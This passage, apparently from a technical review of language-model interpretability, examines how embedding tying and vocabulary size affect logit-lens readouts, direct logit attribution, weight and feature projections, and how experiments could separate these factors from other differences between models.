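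When a target has several tokens, *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) uses the first. This gives a well-defined probability, but an attribution to " New" explains only a preference for that token, so it doesn't distinguish New Zealand from other answers that begin with " New". Gao and Gao instead checked whether their labels were single tokens in the Qwen3, SmolLM3 and Llama 3.2 tokenizers. All except "zorp" were single tokens in all three. Gao and Gao also scored answers over the full token sequence.

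Numbers are harder to compare across models because Gemma splits them into single digits, while Llama 3 keeps up to three digits together. The answer 42, for example, is one token in Llama 3 but two in Gemma. Restricting a test to answers from 0 to 9 would make the tokens match but would also make the test much easier.

Requiring names or cities to be single tokens in every model also changes the sample. The smallest vocabulary usually determines which ones remain, and those tend to be common. A comparison that includes Llama 2, which has 32,000 tokens, will therefore mostly test well-known facts, and its results may not extend to less common names such as Reykjavik.

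When both answers are single tokens, the difference between their logits doesn't depend directly on the number of other tokens in the vocabulary. It is therefore much less sensitive to vocabulary size than a rank, a probability or a centred score. Logit differences still aren't comparable between models, because longer unembedding columns or larger gains produce larger logits. Dividing each component's contribution by the total difference helps, unless the total is close to zero. For example, a component that contributes 2 to a total difference of 0.1 would get a share of 2,000%.

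### Erasure, self-repair and indirect effects

Even a correct split of a logit among components can mislead about what a component does, regardless of tying or vocabulary size. One reason is that later components can erase what an earlier one wrote. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) reports this in GELU-4L, a four-layer model with untied embeddings and a width of 512.

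The output of one first-layer head, L0H2, stayed in the residual stream almost intact until the third layer, where six of the eight heads removed about 90% of it by writing its negative. Hiding L0H2's output from those heads left 91% of it in the stream after that layer's attention, compared with 12% normally, so the heads were reading the output and removing it.

Direct logit attribution gives L0H2 a positive score for what it writes and gives the heads that erase that output a matching negative score. On ordinary text, the two sets of scores had a correlation of −0.70. Janiak and colleagues then wrote four prompts for which L0H2 seemed to help. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", where the model prefers " bottom" to " top" by 1.07. When they replaced L0H2's input with unrelated text, its score for " bottom" hardly changed, because the head wrote much the same thing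 with either input. The same replacement sharply changed the scores of four other high-scoring heads.

A tied embedding can produce large opposing scores like these, but GELU-4L is untied, so such scores aren't a reliable sign of tying. Janiak and colleagues recommend using prompts with different right answers, because a constant contribution then tends to average out. They also recommend checking the result with activation patching, which replaces a component's output with its output from another prompt and reruns the rest of the model. Adding up the scores of a head and the heads that erase its output also helps. So far the evidence for erasure on this scale comes from one head in one small model.

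Self-repair causes the opposite problem, in which removing a component has less effect than its score suggests. In GPT-2 Small, layer 9 heads called name movers copy "Mary" to the output in the prompt above. *Copy Suppression* finds that later heads partly compensate when a researcher disables the name movers. Backup heads, which normally attend less to a name that the name movers are copying, begin to copy it themselves. Negative heads, which push down names that the model is about to predict, push "Mary" down less. If the name movers contribute 3 to the lead, and disabling them raises the later heads' contribution by 2, the lead falls by only 1.

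Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The contribution of 3 is what the name movers wrote in the normal run, while the drop of 1 also reflects how the rest of the model changes when they are disabled. To measure the direct effect by intervention, a researcher can disable the name movers while holding every later component and the final divisor at their original values.

Tying is probably not the main reason for self-repair. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in Pythia, which is untied, but Pythia was also trained without dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training). GPT-Neo is tied and, according to commenters on *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo*, was also trained without dropout. One commenter found that its heads still compensate for each other, but less than in models with dropout. This evidence is informal, but it points to dropout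 more than to tying.

The third limitation is that a direct contribution leaves out a component's effect on what later components write. In Gao and Gao's labelling task, a group of "reader" heads in layers 21 to 29 of Qwen3-4B find the examples that match the new sentence and collect their labels. When Gao and Gao reversed the classes so that the answer flipped, the lead fell by 1.33. The readers' direct contribution fell by only 0.36, while that of attention in the last six layers fell by 1.12.

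Direct attribution traces the answer to the last layers, but patching shows that the readers supply most of the information and later components write most of it to the logits. Replacing the outputs of twenty readers with those from a prompt with flipped classes produced 60% of the full change. When Gao and Gao also stopped the attention heads and MLPs of the last six layers from responding, only about a third of that effect remained.

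In Llama 3.2 3B, stopping the late layers from responding did not reduce the effect, so its readers seem to write to the logits directly. The two models differ in how the answer gets from the readers to the output, but someone who compared them by direct attribution alone could wrongly conclude that they find the answer in different places. Both models have tied embeddings, so tying can't be the cause of this difference.

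A large direct contribution doesn't guarantee that a head is important either. Gema and colleagues disabled heads that contributed strongly to the right answer's logit, but mostly from text unrelated to the hidden fact, and the models answered about as well as before. The researchers also ranked individual heads by activation patching and compared the top ten with their own top ten. The lists shared only two heads for Qwen3-8B and three for Gemma 3 12B.

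Researchers can trace indirect effects by extending the split backwards. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) divides each contribution among the words of the prompt. If the vectors at two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time", and "upon" supplied half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, "upon" gets $5 + 1 = 6$. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* describes transcoders for paths that run through MLPs. A transcoder is a learned substitute for an MLP that breaks its computation into separate features. If attention patterns are held fixed, the direct connection between two such features is linear, so the effect of one on the other splits into a sum, as a logit does.

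## Can weights and learned features be read the same way in tied and untied models?

Direct logit attribution splits a vector that the model computed on a particular prompt. Researchers also multiply the model's fixed weights by $W_U$ and list the top-scoring tokens, which requires no prompt. If the list for one neuron starts with "drinks", "coffee" and "tea", the neuron is probably related to drinks.

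The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes this projection for attention heads, neurons and the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that approximates a residual vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from many thousands.

### Weights that write and weights that read

A neuron in GPT-2's MLPs has two vectors of length $d$. If $x$ is the normalised input to the MLP and $f$ is its activation function, neuron $m$ adds

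$$f(x \cdot k_m)\,v_m$$

to the residual stream. The vector $k_m$ reads from the stream and $v_m$ writes to it. (In Llama and Gemma, each neuron has two reading vectors.) Attention heads also have weights that read and weights that write. In a sparse autoencoder, the encoder vector reads how active a feature is, and the decoder vector is the direction that the feature contributes.

A neuron's output weights $v_m$ write to the residual stream, so they are read using the unembedding matrix $W_U$. In both tied and untied models, the product $v_m W_U$ gives the neuron's direct effect on every logit, up to the scale of the final normalisation. It does not include the effects of $v_m$ through later layers.

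We want to know which tokens activate a reader $k_m$. In the first layer, the residual stream is still mostly the input embedding, so the natural choice is to score every input token with $W_E k_m$. By the late layers, the stream also contains predictions in the directions that $W_U$ decodes, so neither $W_E$ nor $W_U$ is clearly the right matrix for scoring tokens.

In a tied model the two matrices give the same list, so nobody has to choose. In an untied model the choice can reverse the answer. Take the untied "Barack" and "Obama" vectors from earlier and a reader $k = (1, -0.5)$:

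| Token | Score with $W_E$ | Score with $W_U$ |
|---|---|---|
| Barack | 2 | 0.5 |
| Obama | 0 | 2.5 |

This neuron responds to "Barack" as an input, but someone who read it with $W_U$ would call it an "Obama" neuron.

Because of normalisation, readers and writers should be treated differently even in a tied model. An MLP's input is normalised, so a token with a long embedding has no advantage at the first layer, yet $W_E k_m$ ranks long embeddings higher. For readers, it is better to rescale every embedding to the same length and apply the gain of that layer's normalisation. For writers, the token list should keep the unembedding columns at their original lengths, because a longer column produces a larger logit, and should use the gain of the final normalisation.

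### What the early work assumed

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) interpreted only vectors that are written to the residual stream. They treated each MLP output vector as a direct change to the model's output distribution and projected it with the output embedding. This works the same way in an untied model.

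*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) extends the projection to all the weights, including those that read from the residual stream, and uses one matrix throughout. It gives two justifications for reading $k$ this way, but in an untied model they would support different readings.

The first starts from the logit lens. If $W_U^{+}$ is a matrix that undoes $W_U$, so that $W_U W_U^{+} = I$, then

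$$x \cdot k = (x\,W_U)(W_U^{+} k)$$

The first factor is the stream written as token scores, and the second is how much each score contributes to the neuron's activation. In practice, Dar and colleagues replace $W_U^{+}$ with the transpose of $W_U$, because the top entries of the exact inverse represent the vector poorly. The second justification treats $k$ as a detector and uses $W_E k$ to measure how strongly each input embedding activates it. They note that this justification requires the input embedding matrix, and that in GPT-2 the two matrices are the same.

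Most of their evidence comes from GPT-2 medium. In about 5% of its neurons, the reading and writing weights shared at least 15 of their top 100 tokens, often on a theme such as months or organs. They also fine-tuned the top three layers of the smallest GPT-2 to classify film reviews, then projected the change in each weight onto the vocabulary. The changes in the reading weights often gave words like "masterpiece" and "incompetence", but the changes in the writing weights did not. They call this curious, and it is a reason not to assume that writing weights are always easier to interpret.

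Dar and colleagues also used the vocabulary to connect two models. They converted vectors from GPT-2 medium into token scores, then into vectors for the fine-tuned smaller model, with no training. Three of 11 attempts classified reviews with about 70% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. The conversion requires both models to have the same vocabulary. Untied models would allow two conversions, one through the input matrices and one through the output matrices.

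### How many lists would look meaningful by chance?

People are good at finding themes in lists of words, so these methods need a baseline. Geva and colleagues compared real MLP output vectors with random vectors that had the same mean and standard deviation. They asked graduate students to look for patterns shared by at least four of each vector's top 30 tokens.

| Model | Vocabulary size | Tokens that fit a pattern, real vectors | Random vectors |
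|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 37% | 16% |
| WikiLM | 267,744 | 55.1% | 22.7% |

WikiLM is a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, with whole words as tokens. Its lists look much more readable than GPT-2's, but so do its lists from random vectors, and the ratio of real to random is similar in the two models (about 2.4 in WikiLM and 2.3 in GPT-2). All the patterns in WikiLM's random lists were names, which make up a large part of its vocabulary. The vocabulary's contents can therefore make a list look meaningful even when the vector is noise. The two models also differ in training data and architecture, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of vocabulary size.

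The shuffled-weights test by Belrose and colleagues, mentioned earlier for one set of MLP weights, is a similar control. They ran it on an untied model, Pythia 125M (since renamed Pythia 160M), and also tested attention heads and weights that read. For each head, they took the matrix that maps what it reads to what it writes and split it into pairs of directions with a singular value decomposition. With vectors written as rows, the head reads along the left direction in each pair and writes along the right one.

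| Weights | Role | Logit lens, real / shuffled | Tuned lens, real / shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, left directions | read | 0.075 / 0.070 | 0.124 / 0.116 |
| Attention, right directions | write | 0.116 / 0.070 | 0.167 / 0.116 |
| MLP input vectors | read | 0.086 / 0.069 | 0.156 / 0.126 |
| MLP output vectors | write | 0.080 / 0.069 | 0.163 / 0.153 |

All the directions were projected with $W_U$, so in an untied model we would expect the writing directions to score higher. The attention weights fit this well, with writing directions beating the shuffled ones by 0.047 and reading directions by only 0.005. But in the MLPs, the reading directions have the larger margin, at 0.018 against 0.011. The table has no scores for $W_E$, so we can't tell whether the attention heads' reading directions are meaningless as lists of tokens or $W_U$ is the wrong matrix for them.

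The tuned lens raised the real and shuffled scores for the attention outputs almost equally, as it did for the MLP weights, so the gap between the two grew only from 0.047 to 0.051.

Most of the attention directions were no more coherent than shuffled ones, and a minority with high scores pulled up these averages. Both lenses did poorly in preliminary tests on larger models. A small tied model and a large untied one could therefore differ on this measure because of size alone.

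Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the lists could guide an edit. They looked for MLP output vectors with toxic top tokens and switched off the most toxic ones. In OPT-125M, switching off 20 vectors reduced the share of toxic completions from 50% to 43% when they used the logit lens to choose the vectors, and to 39% when they used the tuned lens. The same edit made no significant difference in GPT-2 medium, the smallest GPT-Neo or two small Pythia models. OPT-125M is one of the tied models where the logit lens fails to decode predictions from the residual stream, so a lens can be useful for reading weights even in a model where it does badly on the stream. The edit failed in both tied and untied models, so tying doesn't predict where it works.

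### $W_E$ or $W_U$ for learned features?

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues compared the embedding and unembedding matrices on sparse autoencoder features in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025). One language model turned each feature's token list into a description. Another used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. A description passed if the first five sentences activated the feature more on average than the other five.

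In the larger of their two tests, they projected decoder vectors:

| Model | Embeddings | Features | Pass rate with $W_U$ (95% interval) | Pass rate with $W_E$ (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | tied | 260 | 0.41 (0.35–0.47) | 0.37 (0.31–0.43) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | untied | 320 | 0.14 (0.11–0.19) | 0.12 (0.08–0.16) |
| GPT-2 Small | tied | 120 | 0.20 (0.13–0.28) | 0.13 (0.08–0.21) |

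Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that $W_U$ is better, but I would not take this comparison as evidence for either matrix. Gemma 2 and GPT-2 are tied, so both columns in those rows use the same underlying matrix, and the gaps of 0.04 and 0.07 must come from something else. They could be due to chance, since the descriptions and test sentences vary from run to run. They could also come from the software, since the paper cites TransformerLens, which by default folds the final gain into $W_U$ but not into $W_E$. Llama is the only model here in which the underlying matrices differ, and it has the smallest gap.

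The table also doesn't isolate the effect of tying or vocabulary size. Gemma passes about three times as often as Llama, but tied GPT-2 is much closer to Llama than to Gemma, and each model has its own kind of autoencoder.

The smaller test included encoder vectors, which read from the model's activations. The encoder with $W_E$ should be the natural pair for predicting what activates a feature. In Llama, this pair passed for 16% of 64 features, while the decoder with $W_U$ passed for 27%, although the intervals overlap. A decoder vector can do well on this test because many features promote the same kind of token that activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared descriptions from activating text with descriptions from $W_U$ for 100 Gemma 2 features and found that 41% of the pairs were similar.

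The rest show why the two sides need separate descriptions. For example, one feature responds to text about business and competition but promotes words about war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war". Descriptions from $W_U$ did better than descriptions from activating text on a test of what features do to the model's output. For features of Gemma 2's residual stream, the scores were 56.5% and 49.2%, where chance was 33%.

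Lists from $W_U$ can even help find inputs for features that seem dead, meaning that no text in a large sample activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took such features from Gemma 2 2B and built prompts from their top and bottom tokens, along with tokens whose logits changed when they amplified the feature. These prompts activated 62% of the dead features in the residual stream and 9.1% of those in the MLPs. One token after the start-of-text marker was usually enough. A comparison with randomly chosen tokens would show how much the lists contributed.

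### Following a feature through the layers

Projecting a feature straight onto $W_E$ or $W_U$ ignores every layer in between. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, add those layers back with derivatives, much as the Jacobian lens does for the residual stream. Write $T_{a\to b}$ for the derivative of the stream at layer $b$ with respect to the stream at layer $a$. For a feature at layer $\ell$ with encoder vector $k$ and decoder vector $v$, the two lists come from

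$$s_{\text{in}} = \hat W_E\,T_{0\to\ell}^{\top}\,k, \qquad s_{\text{out}} = v\,T_{\ell\to L}^{\top}\,W_U$$

The first traces the reader back to the input, and the second traces the writer forward to the output. Each row of $\hat W_E$ is the change in the embedding from swapping the current token for another, rescaled to length 1 so that long embeddings have no advantage. The derivatives depend on the text, so they were computed on about 33,000 tokens of sample text. Three samples gave mostly the same top tokens in GPT-2 Small.

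They tested the lists against the model's behaviour. The input score is the share of a feature's most strongly activating tokens that are in the list's top 25. For the output score, they amplified the feature, found the 25 tokens that rose most in the ranking, and counted how many of them were also in the list's top 25.

| Model | Input score, plain $W_E$ | Input score, Query Lens | Output score, plain $W_U$ | Output score, Query Lens |
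|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 7.8% | 39.3% | 12.6% | 15.2% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.7% | 21.8% | 6.1% | 10.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.7% | 14.1% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.9% | 21.7% | 8.3% | 9.4% |

The correction helps readers far more than writers. Plain $W_E$ is nearly useless for readers in three of the four models. This fits McDougall and colleagues' finding that in GPT-2 Small, the first MLP largely replaces the raw embedding and later layers depend little on the original. A reader in layer 6 responds to what the first MLP wrote for "Barack", so comparing it with the raw "Barack" row of $W_E$ gives little information. Using $W_E$ instead of $W_U$ therefore solves only part of the problem in an untied model.

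For writers, the benefit of the full correction depends on depth. In a separate test on Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers, the output score at layer 7 was 1.0% with plain $W_U$ and 4.6% with the full correction. At layer 22, plain $W_U$ scored higher, at 18.3% against 15.6%. Lee, Bang and colleagues attribute this to noise. The derivatives vary from text to text, and layer 22 is so close to the output that little indirect effect is left to capture.

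The tuned lens did slightly worse than plain $W_U$ on the output score in all four models, though it was much better at matching the models' predictions from the residual stream. Its translators are trained on whole residual vectors, which are very different inputs from a single feature.

All four models are tied, so the study can't show whether tying matters. The method already uses $W_E$ for readers and $W_U$ for writers, so it needs no change for an untied model. A test on Llama 3.1 8B, which is untied, would show whether plain $W_E$ works any better when it serves only as the input embedding.

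The effect of vocabulary size is also hard to separate from other factors. GPT-2 has the smallest vocabulary and the highest scores, and a list of 25 tokens may cover less of an idea when a larger vocabulary has more variants of each word. But Gemma 3 models share one vocabulary, and their input scores with Query Lens still fall from 21.8% at 270M to 14.1% at 1B and 11.1% at 4B, with autoencoders of the same width. In GPT-2 Small, switching from an autoencoder with about 32,000 features to one with about 128,000 also lowered the score, from 39.3% to 32.2%.

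## How can a study separate these two factors from other differences between models?

Within Gemma 3, *Query Lens* input scores fell as the models got larger. Someone comparing the smallest Gemma with Llama 3.1 8B might attribute a similar drop to Llama's separate embedding and unembedding matrices. Model size would then be a confound, a difference that accompanies the one under study and could produce the same result.

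### Three families, two factors

GPT-2, Llama and Gemma differ in much more than tying and vocabulary size:

| | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | tied | untied | tied |
| Vocabulary size | 50,257 | 128,256 | 256,000 |
| Parameters | 124 million | 8 billion | 9 billion |
| Layers | 12 | 32 | 42 |
| Training text | about 40 GB | about 15 trillion tokens | about 8 trillion tokens |
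| Position information | learned vectors added to the stream | rotations inside attention | rotations inside attention |
| Normalisation | LayerNorm before each block | RMSNorm before each block | RMSNorm before and after each block |
| Dropout in training | yes | no | no |

Suppose the logit lens first ranks the right answer top 60% of the way through GPT-2's layers, 65% through Llama's and 80% through Gemma's. A researcher could fit

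$$y = a + b\,t + c\,\log_2|V|$$

where $y$ is that depth and $t$ is 1 for a tied model and 0 for an untied one. The solution is $b = 6.5$ and $c = 8.5$, so tying seems to delay the answer by 6.5 percentage points and each doubling of the vocabulary by 8.5. The fit is perfect, but with three unknowns and three models it always is. The number of layers would do as an explanation too, since in these invented figures the answer comes later in each deeper model.

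Confounders can create strong correlations in real data. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) re-examined two measures of loss that researchers use to compare models with different tokenizers. Earlier work had reported a correlation of 0.989 between them across training runs, but removing one confounder reduced it to 0.057.

Adding more model families only partly separates tying from size, because developers tend to untie their larger models. In a sample of Qwen3 and Llama models, the untied ones are mostly the large ones. *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) notes that Gemma models are tied at every size, so comparing them can show the effect of size without a change in tying. If a readout changes as much between a small and a large Gemma as it does between Qwen3-4B (tied) and Qwen3-8B (untied), size alone could explain the Qwen3 change, assuming that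 size has much the same effect in both families.

Qwen3 switches from tied to untied embeddings between 4B and 8B, so researchers can also test for an effect of tying within one model family. An effect of model size should grow gradually along the series, while an effect of tying should appear as a jump between those two models.

### Pairs that differ mainly in tying

The three pairs that Lopardo and colleagues used get closer to isolating tying, but each leaves something else uncontrolled.

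| Tied / untied | What the pair shares | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B / OLMo-1B-0724 | core architecture, size, vocabulary size | version of the training text |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B / Pythia-2.8B | training text, width, 32 layers | tokenizer, position information, layout of each layer |
| Qwen3-4B / Qwen3-8B | tokenizer, 36 layers, general training method | size, width, possibly training text |

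Of the three pairs, OLMo is the best for a lens study because its layers line up one to one and both models use the same vocabulary. Layers with the same number aren't equivalent in Pythia and GPT-Neo, because a Pythia layer runs attention and the MLP in parallel on the same vector, whereas GPT-Neo's MLP reads the residual stream after attention has added to it. Their tokenizers also differ, so one comparison covered only 36,938 tokens. The Qwen3 models have equal depth, which helps with plots by layer, but Alibaba has not published their training data.

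A result that holds in all three pairs is more convincing than one from a single pair, because no one confound is present in all three. But with only three pairs, all of them would agree by chance a quarter of the time if each were equally likely to show an effect in either direction.

Training small models for the purpose avoids most of these problems. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, trained 108 OLMo-style models, including tied and untied versions at three sizes. They measured the average cosine similarity between the token vectors in $W_U$ and the effective rank of $W_U$, which is roughly the share of the available dimensions that the matrix substantially uses.

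| Parameters outside the embeddings | Average similarity, tied / untied | Effective rank, tied / untied | Loss, tied / untied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 0.87 / 0.91 | 56% / 49% | 6.78 / 6.68 |
| 28 million | 0.69 / 0.79 | 81% / 74% | 5.00 / 4.97 |
| 75 million | 0.56 / 0.66 | 88% / 85% | 4.59 / 4.62 |

Kulkarni and colleagues found that tying made the output vectors overlap less at every size. In *Representational Capacity*, nearly all the models with high overlap were tied, but that study grouped models by their input vectors. The vectors in a tied matrix could easily overlap more than those in an untied input matrix and less than those in an untied output matrix, so both results could be right. Researchers who compare tied and untied models therefore have to specify which of the untied model's two matrices they use.

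Training settings can affect effective rank more than tying does. Among the 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, effective rank ranged from about 40% to 80%, while tying changed it by less than 7 percentage points. Larger batches consistently raised it, and weaker weight decay lowered it. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore recommend comparing such measures only between models with matched training settings, which rules out comparing GPT-2 with Llama.

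Tied and untied models that are otherwise identical still differ in parameter count, because untying adds a matrix. In *Leviathan* (2026), untying a 400-million-parameter model brought it to 611 million. The larger model did slightly worse, with a validation loss of 2.801 nats against 2.784, so the extra parameters don't necessarily give the untied model an advantage. It makes sense for a lens study to keep the layers identical and let the total parameter count vary, because the lens is meant to show what happens in the layers.

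### Models that differ mainly in vocabulary

*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) provides 14 models with untied embeddings, the same layers, the same mix of training data and the same starting values for any tokens they share. Only the tokenizers differ, with vocabularies ranging from 259 to more than 256,000 entries. They include the tokenizers of GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2, so a researcher can run the " Mary" and " John" prompt through the three models that use them. If the readouts differ as much as they do between the original GPT-2, Llama and Gemma, the tokenizer alone could account for the gap.

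A difference in readouts between models with different tokenizers would not show that vocabulary size was responsible, because the tokenizers also differ in their algorithms, training text and rules for splitting numbers and contractions. Several tokenizers have around 250,000 tokens, so comparing the models that use them would show how much a readout varies when vocabulary size hardly changes. The models were also trained on different amounts of text. Each was trained on about 100 billion tokens, which is 278 GB of text with the Comma tokenizer and 471 GB with Gemma 2's. No design can equalise both the amount of text and the number of training steps, and Altıntaş and colleagues chose to equalise steps because they have a large effect on performance.

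A newer suite, VISTA, varies vocabulary size more systematically. In *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026) trained 130-million-parameter models in five languages, with two tokenizer algorithms and eight vocabulary sizes. The sizes run from 8,192 to 114,688, a fourteenfold range, compared with eightfold from Llama 2 to Gemma 2. They also trained some versions with 350 million parameters, in which the embedding parameters grow from 17 million to 201 million. Those counts match separate embedding and unembedding matrices at a width of 1,024, so the models appear to be untied.

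VISTA's drawback is that its models are weak and score near chance on several benchmarks. A lens can't find the layer where "Paris" appears if the model never produces "Paris", so simple grammar or completing common phrases would be a safer test than factual recall.

Changing the vocabulary can change the model as well as the readout. *TokEval* (Meister, 2026) cites a causal estimate by Lesci and colleagues that representing a string as one token instead of two can raise its probability up to 17-fold. A 17-fold increase adds about 2.8 to the log-probability, which is as large as many of the logit differences that attribution studies decompose.

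A tokenizer transplant replaces a model's vocabulary and keeps its trained layers. Goddard and Neto (2025), in *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, do this without further training. They take a second model that already uses the new tokenizer and express its vector for each new token as a weighted sum of its vectors for a few tokens in both vocabularies. They then apply the same weights to the first model's vectors for those shared tokens to get the new token's vector. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes using this method to replace the 151,000-token vocabulary of three Qwen3 models with a 49,000-token Portuguese one. The models kept much of their performance on harder benchmarks but got worse at tasks that depend on predicting text well.

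This loss is a problem for a lens study because the layers now receive text split in ways they never trained on. A study can avoid the problem by using prompts that both tokenizers split into the same tokens. If those tokens keep their old vectors, the residual stream at every layer is the same before and after the transplant, and only the competing tokens differ.

A researcher can measure the effect of extra candidate tokens without a transplant by deleting columns from $W_U$ before applying the lens. If "Paris" ranks 300th among Gemma's 256,000 tokens but 60th among those that GPT-2 also has, then 240 of the tokens ranked above it are not in GPT-2's vocabulary. This test takes little compute and works on any released model, but it can't show how training with a larger vocabulary changes the layers.

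### Training small models in a two-by-two layout

The most direct way to separate the two factors is to train every combination of them. With 12 layers and a width of 768, like GPT-2 Small, the four models would have roughly these sizes:

| | 50,000 tokens | 250,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tied | 123 million | 277 million |
| Untied | 162 million | 469 million |

The layers have 85 million parameters in all four models. The models should have the same training text, settings and starting values for the layers. The smaller vocabulary should be the first 50,000 entries of the larger one, so that all four models have every token in it. Byte-pair encoding makes this easy because it builds its vocabulary one merge at a time. Schaeffer and Koyejo built 81 nested vocabularies this way.

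Let $y$ be any measure of a readout. The effect of tying is the average of the two tied-minus-untied gaps, one for each vocabulary size. The interaction is the difference between those gaps:

$$(y_{\text{tied},250} - y_{\text{untied},250}) - (y_{\text{tied},50} - y_{\text{untied},50})$$

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The same tied–untied gap at both vocabulary sizes | Tying has an effect of its own |
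| A gap between vocabulary sizes that vanishes when the lens ranks only shared tokens | Extra candidates cause it, not the layers |
| A gap between vocabulary sizes that remains on shared tokens | The vocabulary, or the different number of training steps, changed what the layers learned |
| A tied–untied gap only at 250,000 tokens | The effect of tying depends on the vocabulary, so a result from GPT-2 may not apply to Gemma |
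| No gap larger than the spread between seeds | Differences between families probably have other causes, at least in small models |

Each cell needs several random seeds. Schaeffer and Koyejo found that benchmark scores in Meister's models varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much across tokenizers as between repeated runs. If a readout has standard deviation $s$ across seeds, and each cell has $n$ seeds, the standard error is $s/\sqrt n$ for the effect of tying and $2s/\sqrt n$ for the interaction. Measuring the interaction with the same precision therefore takes four times as many runs.

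The experiment needs only modest compute. VISTA's small models took about 8 to 12 GPU-hours each, so five seeds in each cell would take something like 160 to 240 GPU-hours, and more for the large vocabulary. Shravan resolved a loss gap of 0.083 ± 0.007 nats with only three seeds at 124 million parameters, but that experiment changed two factors at once. It replaced the learned input table with one computed from each token's bytes, which can't share a matrix with the output, so the new model was untied and the baseline was tied. An untied baseline with ordinary embeddings would show how much of the gap came from untying.

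A study also needs to account for the starting values of the embedding tables. *onóna* (2026) describes a model that averages two independently initialised tables, and notes that the average starts with a lower variance than a single table. A difference in initial scale could be mistaken for an effect of sharing.

A study should also take every measurement before training begins, because only changes from these starting values can reflect learning. Schaeffer and Koyejo found that even when models give all tokens equal probability, bits per byte varies with vocabulary size and is lowest near 24,000 tokens on English web text. Tied and untied models also differ before training. With typical starting weights (a standard deviation of 0.02) and a width of 768, a normalised raw embedding in a tied model gives its own token a logit of about $0.02 \times 768 \approx 15$, while the other logits are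 close to zero. The logit lens would therefore give the input token about 99% probability in a tied model, but would give a nearly uniform distribution in an untied one.

### Untying a model partway through training

Another design starts from a single tied model and continues training it as two branches, on the same text in the same order. One branch stays tied, while the other gets separate $W_E$ and $W_U$ matrices that both start as copies of the shared matrix. At the split, the branches give identical outputs and lens readouts, so later differences come from untying or from numerical noise. OLMo-1B would be a good candidate because its developers published intermediate checkpoints.

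In a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, varunneal (2025) did something similar, submitting a record that unties the input and output matrices two thirds of the way through training. The record also changed several other things, so its training time doesn't show how much untying helped. ClassicLarry, who contributed the idea, offered a self-described "shaky hypothesis" that the input embedding, whose gradients are sparse, benefits early on from sharing the output's updates, but that the two roles later need different vectors.

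A lens study can refine this design by freezing $W_U$ in both branches and letting only the untied branch change $W_E$, so that both branches use the same lens. If the middle layers stay equally readable as $W_E$ moves away from $W_U$, their readability doesn't depend on the two matrices being equal. The researcher should check that $W_E$ moved before drawing this conclusion. If the layers become harder to read, shared input vectors were helping.

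This design can't replace training from scratch, because the layers have already adapted to a shared matrix. A lack of change would show that the trained layers continue to work the same way, but tying could still have influenced how they developed.

### One head in GPT-2 and one in Llama

Suppose that a head in GPT-2 Small directly contributes 1.20 to the logit difference between " Mary" and " John" on a prompt, while the most similar head in Llama 3 8B contributes 0.15. The Llama head may have a smaller effect, it may act through later layers, or it may contribute the same share of a smaller total logit difference.

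Activation patching can tell these apart because it measures a change in the model's actual output. In the second prompt here, Mary gives the drink, so that " John" becomes the right answer, and the patch puts the head's output from that prompt into a run on the original. If $\Delta$ is the logit of " Mary" minus that of " John", the head's share of the effect is

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{original}} - \Delta_{\text{patched}}}{\Delta_{\text{original}} - \Delta_{\text{second}}}$$

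A study can measure the direct share of the effect by repeating the patch with every later component and the final divisor held fixed. Here are invented results for GPT-2 and three possible Llamas. In each case, the lead and the head's direct contribution keep the same size on the second prompt but change sign.

| Case | Direct contribution | Lead, original prompt | Lead after patching | Direct share | Full share |
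|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.20 | 3.00 | 0.60 | 40% | 40% |
| Llama: the head does less | 0.15 | 3.00 | 2.70 | 5% | 5% |
| Llama: the effect is indirect | 0.15 | 3.00 | 0.60 | 5% | 40% |
| Llama: the logit differences are smaller | 0.15 | 0.375 | 0.075 | 40% | 40% |

The three Llamas have the same direct attribution, but patching gives a different pair of shares for each. Patching also exposes mistakes in the attribution. If a script leaves out the final gain, its score for a head will differ from the direct share measured by patching.

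Choosing the matching head is harder than the table suggests. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads and Llama 3 8B has 1,024, so Llama might divide the same job among several heads that look unimportant individually. Patching groups of heads together makes the comparison fairer.

Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. Both prompts here call for a name, so a head that makes the model expect a name would get a share near zero. The two prompts also need to have the same number of tokens under each model's tokenizer, with the names in matching positions. Finally, a patched run combines activations from two different texts, which can put the model in a state that no real text would produce.

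Self-repair can also hide a head's importance. If dropout makes self-repair stronger in GPT-2, a head's full share could be smaller there than in Llama because later components compensate better, not because the head is less important. Holding later components fixed removes their response, but it also removes the indirect effects that patching was supposed to measure.

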